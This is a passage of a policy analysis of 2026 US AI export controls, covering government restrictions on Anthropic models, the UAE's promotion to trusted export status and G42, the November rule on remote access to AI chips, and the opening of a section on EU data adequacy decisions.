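The terms of the final withdrawal applied to the supplier, Anthropic. According to 9to5Mac, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for foreign users of either model, but on 30 June it was still coordinating with officials about giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including those abroad.

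### The case for speed

An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, whereas a normal regulation goes through public notice and comment, which can take months. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the interagency process used for licences. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

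If attackers can get past a model's safeguards, every day of open access helps them, and a government that waits for a full rule may act too late. A mistaken order restricting access is also easier to reverse than one restricting weights, since the provider can switch the service back on. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, cited the two weeks between the order and the first exemptions as evidence that officials had worked quickly.

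Customers may not recover as easily. Legion told the court it could not regain the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Urgency can justify sending the first letter without consultation, but it does not explain why the department published no criteria for lifting the order, even though the four House members had asked for them within a week.

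### Countries that depend on American models

For other governments, the order confirmed a risk that had been mostly theoretical. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, emphasise that customers lost a working service without notice and usually without any contractual remedy. Companies plan for a supplier's technical failure or bankruptcy, but here the supplier was operating normally and the law barred it from serving them. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

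Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Other powers responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on their own systems: Galileo in Europe, GLONASS in Russia and BeiDou in China. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, because promises of continued access were never fully credible.

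Few countries can do the same for AI, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with their neighbours and run models on their own hardware. Downloaded open-weight models are useful insurance because no foreign government can switch them off.

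Chinese open-weight models only partly protect a country against losing access to American ones. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models whose safeguards they had turned off. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. China could also restrict its companies' future releases, so a country that relies on them may only replace its dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

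Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger to national security lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. But their argument about trust does not depend on a serious attack having occurred during those 18 days. Allied governments learned that the United States could cut them off along with its adversaries, and they have no formal assurance that it will not do so again.

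### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the licence order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities determines whether the framework covers it. The executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

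OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got clearance for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the Anthropic order, no developer could regard such a request as voluntary. The group is critical of the administration, but Kessler's testimony supports its point. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools" available if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

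The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying what three people told Axios, describes a review that covers only closed models, takes place in secure facilities, and limits the developer's own use of a model during the 30 days. In October the text was still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

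## The United Arab Emirates' promotion to trusted export status in 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5, alongside Germany and Japan. Until then, the UAE had been in Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier states coordinate their controls.

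### G42's Chinese ties and its assurances

American doubts about the UAE centred on G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, Middle East Eye's summary of a Financial Times report, states that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given China technology to extend the range of air-to-air missiles.

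In 2023 the CIA sent an officer to Abu Dhabi to assess whether Tahnoon could be trusted with advanced American AI, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*. After American officials raised concerns, G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and strengthened its compliance. In 2024 it also gave up a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

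Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. A Microsoft spokesman quoted in *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) said the agreement was helping to bring G42 up to the highest American export control standards. Many members of Congress remained sceptical. When staff of the House committee on China arranged to meet G42 and Emirati officials, the UAE's ambassador personally intervened to stop the meetings, according to a committee spokesperson quoted in *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*.

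### The 2025 framework and the first licences

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework. Under a preliminary agreement that year, the UAE was to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In return, it promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. G42 (2026) describes the planned five-gigawatt campus as the largest outside the United States.

The first large approval came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. Air Freight News' *Statement on UAE and Saudi chip exports* (2025) reproduces the announcement, which made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

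### What the July rule allows

Moving the UAE to A:5 would by itself have freed the whole country from the licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS was then enforcing that requirement only for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and listed the exempt recipients.

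| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Available | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Available | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence | Not available | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not available | None |
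| All other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed | Not available | None |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Mondaq points out that brokers and other intermediaries do not have to be listed. Oracle's Emirati subsidiary, for example, would need a licence to sell its servers to a bank in Dubai, because the bank is not on the list. The rule sets no terms of its own for customers who use G42's chips over a network.

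License Exception STA covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment. BIS normally trusts A:5 countries as a whole, but in the UAE it vets particular recipients, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). BIS approved government agencies as a class, without vetting each one. The law firm also notes that the change appears to make Emirati government bodies eligible for intrusion software and network surveillance tools under a separate exception, which BIS mentioned only in general terms.

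Other companies can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They are to consider American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". But National Law Review found no guidance on what an applicant must submit to demonstrate these, so an Emirati data-centre company could spend heavily on security without knowing whether it had done enough.

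### The stated grounds

Some of BIS's reasons for the promotion concerned oversight. It called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls, which cover sensitive goods that enter, leave or pass through the country. It also cited the Emirati government's commitment to protect sensitive technology, and noted that BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE to work with local authorities against smuggling networks.

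The other reasons are military and commercial. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the UAE supported Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and its direct investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The UAE's ambassador relies on the same history of alliance and trade in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026).

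Military partnership does not fully explain the decision either. Israel fought in the same campaign and is not in A:5.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release for the rule, states that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, describe the chip approvals as subject to that promise. But the rule contains no investment target and no procedure for withdrawing approval if the UAE falls short.

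An investment condition can be easy to check, but it does not show where chips or models will end up. Whether a country can meet it depends on the country's wealth, not the quality of its controls. The Commerce Department's withdrawn draft of February 2026 had a similar condition for very large clusters, but paired it with security assurances from the host government.

### The missing evidence of oversight

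BIS published no data, such as numbers of inspections, seizures or prosecutions, to support its claims about Emirati controls. BIS also did not report in its notice whether G42 had met the conditions of its 2025 licence. It estimated only administrative effects, which were about 50 fewer licence applications a year and a saving of $950.

The export control officer is at least a concrete arrangement. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), the political economist June Park says it may make Emirati compliance easier for Washington to assess than Saudi compliance. But the officer's presence shows only that BIS can look for diversion, and BIS did not publish what it found. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of BIS had described enforcement as understaffed.

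In a letter released by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, House members complained that the department had loosened controls without evidence that it had reduced the risk of proliferation or diversion. Officials may have such evidence in classified or commercially confidential files, but other governments still cannot learn from the UAE's case what standard they would have to meet.

Citing three former officials and two other people, Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that career officials in the department warned against the change. According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of that article, *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*, staff recommended in 2025 that the department keep its restrictions on the UAE. They believed that G42 relied on insecure systems that outsiders could reach, and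 that it used Huawei equipment and services.

The claim about Huawei seems to conflict with reports that G42 had removed the company's equipment. The removal may have been incomplete, the staff may have relied on old information, or the two accounts may refer to different parts of the group. An independent audit could settle this, but BIS did not cite one.

### Politics, money and the case for named recipients

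Critics argue that the UAE bought or earned its status by means unrelated to oversight. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. MGX later used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, condemned the rule because of these deals and the reported risk of diversion to China. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

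The evidence that the promotion rewarded military help is stronger than the evidence that the cryptocurrency deal influenced it, because BIS itself cites the UAE's role in the war. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India, whose trade status improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The case for the cryptocurrency deal's influence is circumstantial, and the UAE had sought chips since the Biden administration, which had already agreed to supply some under strict security conditions.

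A defender of the rule can reply that BIS did not lift the licence requirement for advanced chips across the whole country. A trading company in Dubai still needs a licence, so the simplest pass-through is no easier than before. Approved recipients also remain subject to the general controls on prohibited users and uses. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the decision inaccurate, and that his company argued the new status would strengthen AI security.

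This reply is a good answer to worries about unknown middlemen but a weaker one to worries about G42, which is on the list. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren cited reports that American intelligence had intercepted communications about a Chinese plan to use G42 to steal American technology. Approving a company by name reduces that risk only if officials have examined the company and keep examining it.

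In some respects G42 now faces less scrutiny than it did under its licence. The rule has no equivalent of the 35,000-chip limit or the 2025 security and reporting requirements, although the two governments may have agreed on some such requirements elsewhere. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. Earlier licences for G42 had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in G42's position would have had to meet detailed storage standards and report its chips twice a year to become a validated end user.

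### What the expiry date adds

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for 270 days. Under the preamble to the rule, they must apply through the advisory-opinion process to keep their status if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. The regulatory text, however, ends the authorisation automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention becoming a US company. A change of ownership alone might therefore not be enough to keep the authorisation.

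The expiry date means that a company's listing lapses if officials do nothing. BIS can amend any listing, but removing a company from a permanent one requires someone in the government to notice a problem, build a case and accept a diplomatic quarrel with the host country. When a listing expires, the company has to seek renewal, and officials can ask for customer records or an inspection before they agree. The expiry also gives G42 a reason to avoid a scandal in the meantime.

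The expiry date gives less protection against purchases made before it. The rule does not stop G42 from buying several years' supply of chips by April, or require it to return them if its approval lapses. The approvals for the eight American companies and the government agencies have no expiry date, and neither does the UAE's place in A:5.

The rule also does not define "US company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) considers several possibilities, including incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake, and a separate board for sensitive parts of the business. Incorporation might barely change how G42 runs its data centres. American control could matter more for oversight, because American investigators with a warrant can demand data that US companies hold abroad. American control would also undermine one of G42's selling points, that foreign governments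 can use its data centres without coming under American law.

EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want the deadline as a checkpoint, as leverage in wider economic negotiations, or as a way to get an American stake in G42. Only the first of these purposes requires a security review. If G42 applies again, officials will have to consider its compliance record under the published criteria. If BIS extends the date or accepts new shareholders as sufficient, G42 could keep its access without such a review.

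### Developments since July

Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to CoinGape. By early November, G42 would say only that it already had substantial American ties and was still assessing its options. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the existing status without restructuring G42.

Other Gulf states have obtained chips through separate approvals. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar on 23 November. Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies own in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, a state-owned company.

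In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marked five countries as diversion risks in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The UAE was not among them, but BIS warned in the same rule that it may downgrade the export status of any country that tolerates evasion of the new remote-access controls. That warning gives the UAE an oversight-related reason to police its data centres, even after April 2027.

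## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule extends American export controls from shipments of advanced AI chips to computing power rented from data centres abroad. In its announcement in *News and Updates* (2026), BIS attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

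### Renting what Chinese companies could not buy

In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether the rule covered a Malaysian data centre that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. Many companies assumed it did not, since BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

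National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Import figures cannot show how many of those chips served local customers, how many were rented by Chinese companies, and how many were smuggled on to China.

### Megaspeed

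The best-known company in this trade is Megaspeed International, a cloud provider in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. Megaspeed lists between two and ten employees on LinkedIn, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* cites trade records in which its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026.

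Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That business looked lawful under BIS's published advice. American investigators also suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of the chips themselves to China, which would have been illegal under any reading of the rules.

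Megaspeed denies this. In a December 2025 statement quoted in NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers. None of the three has published its findings. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips, which could settle part of the question if the firm publishes the inventory.

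Investigators have moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs service began a separate one in February 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the Singapore investigators found too little evidence that Alice Huang, a former managing director, had made false declarations about servers. They gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

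The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

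Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, doubts that listing Megaspeed will achieve much. The department left out a designation that would have extended the listing to foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate worldwide rule already brings the advanced chips under American law wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips. For the advanced ones, the listing replaces an ordinary licence review with a presumption of denial.

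### Evidence of smuggling

Prosecutors have documented physical smuggling in more detail in other cases. In March 2026 the United States charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with diverting servers to China. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* describes the alleged route. Starting in 2024, Super Micro sold $2.5 billion of servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. Many were assembled in the United States and shipped through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. Brokers then forwarded them to China in unmarked boxes.

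About a fifth of the shipments by value ($500 million) went out in a few weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Diffusion Rule would have started requiring licences for large orders from the region. Prosecutors quote a message in which Liaw urged the buyer to speed up before the deadline. If the prosecutors are right, the people involved expected a licence requirement to hinder them. That is some evidence that such requirements work, although smugglers may have feared a rule they could later have learned to evade.

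Prosecutors call one defendant, the outside contractor Ting-Wei Sun, a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw denies the charges.

In February 2025, after raiding 22 locations, Singapore charged three men with lying to Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers they bought. Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025) puts the sums involved at about $250 million for two of the men and $140 million for the third. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* that his government did not know whether they had stayed there.

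Singapore charged the men with fraud, not with breaking export controls. A minister quoted in CNA's *3 men charged with fraud* said that Singapore is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Singapore might have had no case if the men had told the suppliers the truth, even if the servers were going to China.

### Licences for five countries

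When American prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, exporters generally did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so a smuggler only had to deceive the supplier. The first part of the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

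BIS will decide applications case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its authorities work with BIS on enforcement. No other American AI measure of 2025 or 2026 comes as close to a public test of a country's oversight. Indonesia, for example, could improve its companies' chances of approval by inspecting more shipments or answering BIS's requests for records. But the test concerns only diversion, so an Indonesian law on the safety of AI models would not count towards either factor.

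The test also makes a company's application depend partly on its government's record. A careful data centre in Thailand may have to wait for a licence, or not get one, because Thai customs officers are slow to cooperate. This is unfair to the data centre, but it gives local companies a reason to press their government for better controls.

Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report that gives, for each shipment, the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

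A smaller set of provisions deals with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. The factories now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips if the designer has neither approved nor authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel cannot get authorised status, which is open only to companies from Taiwan and two of BIS's country groups. Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

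### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The second part of the rule applies worldwide, including in Germany and Japan. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau. No licence exception is available, and BIS will review applications case by case.

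TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758. A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer hardware:

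| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold applies to the total computing access that companies from restricted countries get, not to the size of the data centre. An operator that has 100,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to one Chinese company is below the threshold, while an operator that has 1,000 and rents 400 to each of two Chinese companies is above it, because BIS adds the two companies' access together.

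BIS also adds up access across linked data centres. Without this provision, an operator with five sites could rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies at each one. No site would exceed 12 million TPP, but the customers would have access to 3,500 chips, totalling about 55 million TPP. A digital link between the sites is enough for the provision to apply, so the operator cannot avoid it by putting them in different countries.

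Some data centres below the threshold still need a licence. BIS now interprets the words "for an entity" in its 2023 control to include exports to a data centre where a restricted-country company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If a site with 600 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company, the company gets only 6.3 million TPP, but that is two-thirds of the site's capacity, so the 2023 control would apply.

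### How the rule counters evasion

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 2,000 H100s, or about 32 million TPP, from a data centre in Malaysia. It could sign the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary's ultimate parent would still be in China. The developer might then sell the subsidiary to a friendly owner. BIS anticipated such "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" by requiring sellers to find out whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight notes that this covers control as well as ownership, so a customer might count as Chinese if a Chinese investor controlled its decisions through a contract.

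The developer could instead pay a Japanese company to rent the chips and train the model, but the rule covers this too. It requires a licence if the exporter has reason to know that a customer from outside the restricted countries is training models for a restricted-country company, taking part in such training, or supplying models to such a company.

The last of these conditions could affect many ordinary AI developers. For example, if a French developer trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia and sells it to a Chinese bank, the data centre may now fall within the rule. Although BIS abolished its control on model weights in the same document, its authority over chips still gives it some influence over where foreign-made models go.

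If the data centre begins with Malaysian customers and later rents the 2,000 chips to the Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which also needs a licence. Whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even a company that bought them second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. According to National Law Review, suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement.

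The data centre might also buy foreign-made servers that contain American chips. The de minimis allowance does not apply to these servers, so a single covered chip brings a system within the new control.

Sellers must obtain information about how a data centre checks its own customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre cannot provide enough, or will not (for example, because it wants to hide the developer), BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that ships without answers therefore risks liability, whereas under older rules it could often protect itself by learning little about its customer's business.

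The remaining device is aimed at governments that tolerate evasion. BIS says it will watch for them, and Greenberg Traurig lists the possible consequences: restrictions on the country's exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, a lower export status, and Entity List designations for the people or companies involved. The threat gives the Malaysian government a reason to act against the data centre itself. But BIS would have to decide when poor enforcement amounts to toleration, and trade and diplomatic interests could easily influence that decision.

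### What the rule leaves open

WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders allowed more than twice as much computing power. However, access just below the threshold is of limited use on its own for training the most advanced models. Running continuously at their maximum 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount that made a model's weights subject to the Diffusion Rule. Real training runs are much less efficient, so they would take longer.

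The greater risk is that a Chinese company rents chips from many unconnected operators. Ten of them could each provide 700 H100s without exceeding 12 million TPP, unless BIS regarded their data centres as linked. Training one large model across ten separate sites would be slow and difficult, but the company could run copies of a finished model without this problem because each site could handle its own requests.

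The new control also does not apply to data centres in the United States. As National Law Review explains, it restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. The control's text does not stop a Chinese company from renting that chip, but American authorities can inspect the site and demand its records more easily than they could in Malaysia.

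BIS exempted computing power used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, software or other new content, and The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that it excludes recommenders that incorporate generative models. Compliance is hard to check because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator may not know what a customer is running, even if it knows who the customer is.

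Hidden ownership will be harder to detect than a Chinese subsidiary that carries its parent's name. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Megaspeed's only listed director is a Singaporean. When its reporters visited the registered address of the company's parent, Swiftdata, in early November, they found an interior design firm. The Apex loan shows that a lender with a claim on a whole business may also have considerable power over it without owning any shares, and a chip seller will learn of the loan only if somebody discloses it.

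How well BIS can enforce its rules abroad depends on what a company has to lose. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million over sales of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei. In February of that year, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company through its Korean subsidiary. South Korea's place on BIS's approved list did not prevent this. Both companies do much of their business under American law, and Bosch reported itself. For a small data-centre operator with no American assets, the main sanction is cutting off future chips, which does not affect the chips it already has.

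BIS also needs help from the governments it is judging. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day BIS came to inspect the company in June 2025, four months after Singapore began its own investigation. The ministry attributed the lack of evidence against Alice Huang partly to the limited information it got from the United States and other countries. If BIS marks down a country for poor cooperation, BIS may be partly at fault.

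US senators are considering proposals to track chips, according to The Korea Times. Location tracking could help against smuggling of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case by showing that a server had left Malaysia for China. It would not detect remote access, because customers can rent a chip's computing power without moving the chip.

### Disputed legal authority

The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November, American export controls did not stop data centres from giving restricted countries remote access. BIS disagrees, stating in the rule's preamble that the 2023 control was never limited to shipments directly to Chinese companies, and it tells companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable".

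BIS's legal position is strongest for new shipments, because the chips still have to cross a border and the government has long attached conditions to the use of exported goods. It is weaker when a data centre only changes its customers, because nothing moves and BIS has to call the change a transfer. The claim about the past is the weakest, because BIS's published advice suggested the opposite. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) said that its guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. BIS can reply that its older advice concerned the service, not the export of the hardware, but few companies would have drawn that distinction.

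Congress could settle BIS's authority over remote access for future cases by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Otherwise, a court might have to decide, probably after an operator penalised by BIS sues.

### Responses from governments and companies

Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use would help officials notice missing servers, since a site that imported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 2,000 would have to account for the difference. It would not show who was renting the remaining servers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the blacklisting that his country would continue its own investigation of Megaspeed.

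Critics in Washington complained mostly that the government had acted too late. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for not having listed Megaspeed, and asked whether Nvidia had known who its customers were. Even after the listing, senators from both parties demanded an explanation for the delay. Nvidia says it has set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

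Law firms have focused on the cost of compliance and the unclear parts of the text. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted-country customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The comment period runs until January 2027.

Data centres that already provide more than the threshold amount to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator whose chips arrived lawfully years ago and whose customers have not changed may therefore have to apply for a licence without knowing exactly what the law forbids.

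## Adequacy decisions for personal data

European Union law on personal data sets out a full test that a country can pass to get onto an approved list, which none of the American AI measures of 2025 and 2026 does. Since 1995 the EU has generally barred companies from sending people's data to countries outside the EU, because they could otherwise avoid European privacy rules by moving the data abroad. The main exception is an adequacy decision, a formal finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that another country's protections are good enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now contains the test for these decisions.

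### What the Commission has to examine

Article 44 of the GDPR covers both the first transfer of personal data out of the EU and any onward transfer to another country. Neither may undermine the protection the regulation gives people. If a French hospital sends patient records to a laboratory in Canada, and the laboratory sends them on to a contractor in Vietnam, Article 44 applies to both transfers.

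Under Article 45, the Commission can approve a whole country, a territory or a particular sector. Companies can then send data there without asking anyone for permission. The criteria are in the regulation's chapter on *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, so any government can read them. The Commission must consider:

- the country's law and how its authorities apply it, including respect for human rights, the government's access to data for policing and national security, and whether people can enforce their rights in court
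- the country's own rules on onward transfer, and whether companies there comply with them
- whether it has at least one independent supervisory authority that works effectively and has adequate powers of enforcement
- its international commitments, particularly on data protection.

Without the onward-transfer criterion, a country with excellent privacy laws but no limits on data exports could win approval and then serve as a transit point.

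Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2025), counted 15 approved countries and territories in May 2025. They included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but also Uruguay, Andorra and the Faroe Islands. Evidently, a small country with little military or commercial weight can qualify.

### The standard of essential equivalence

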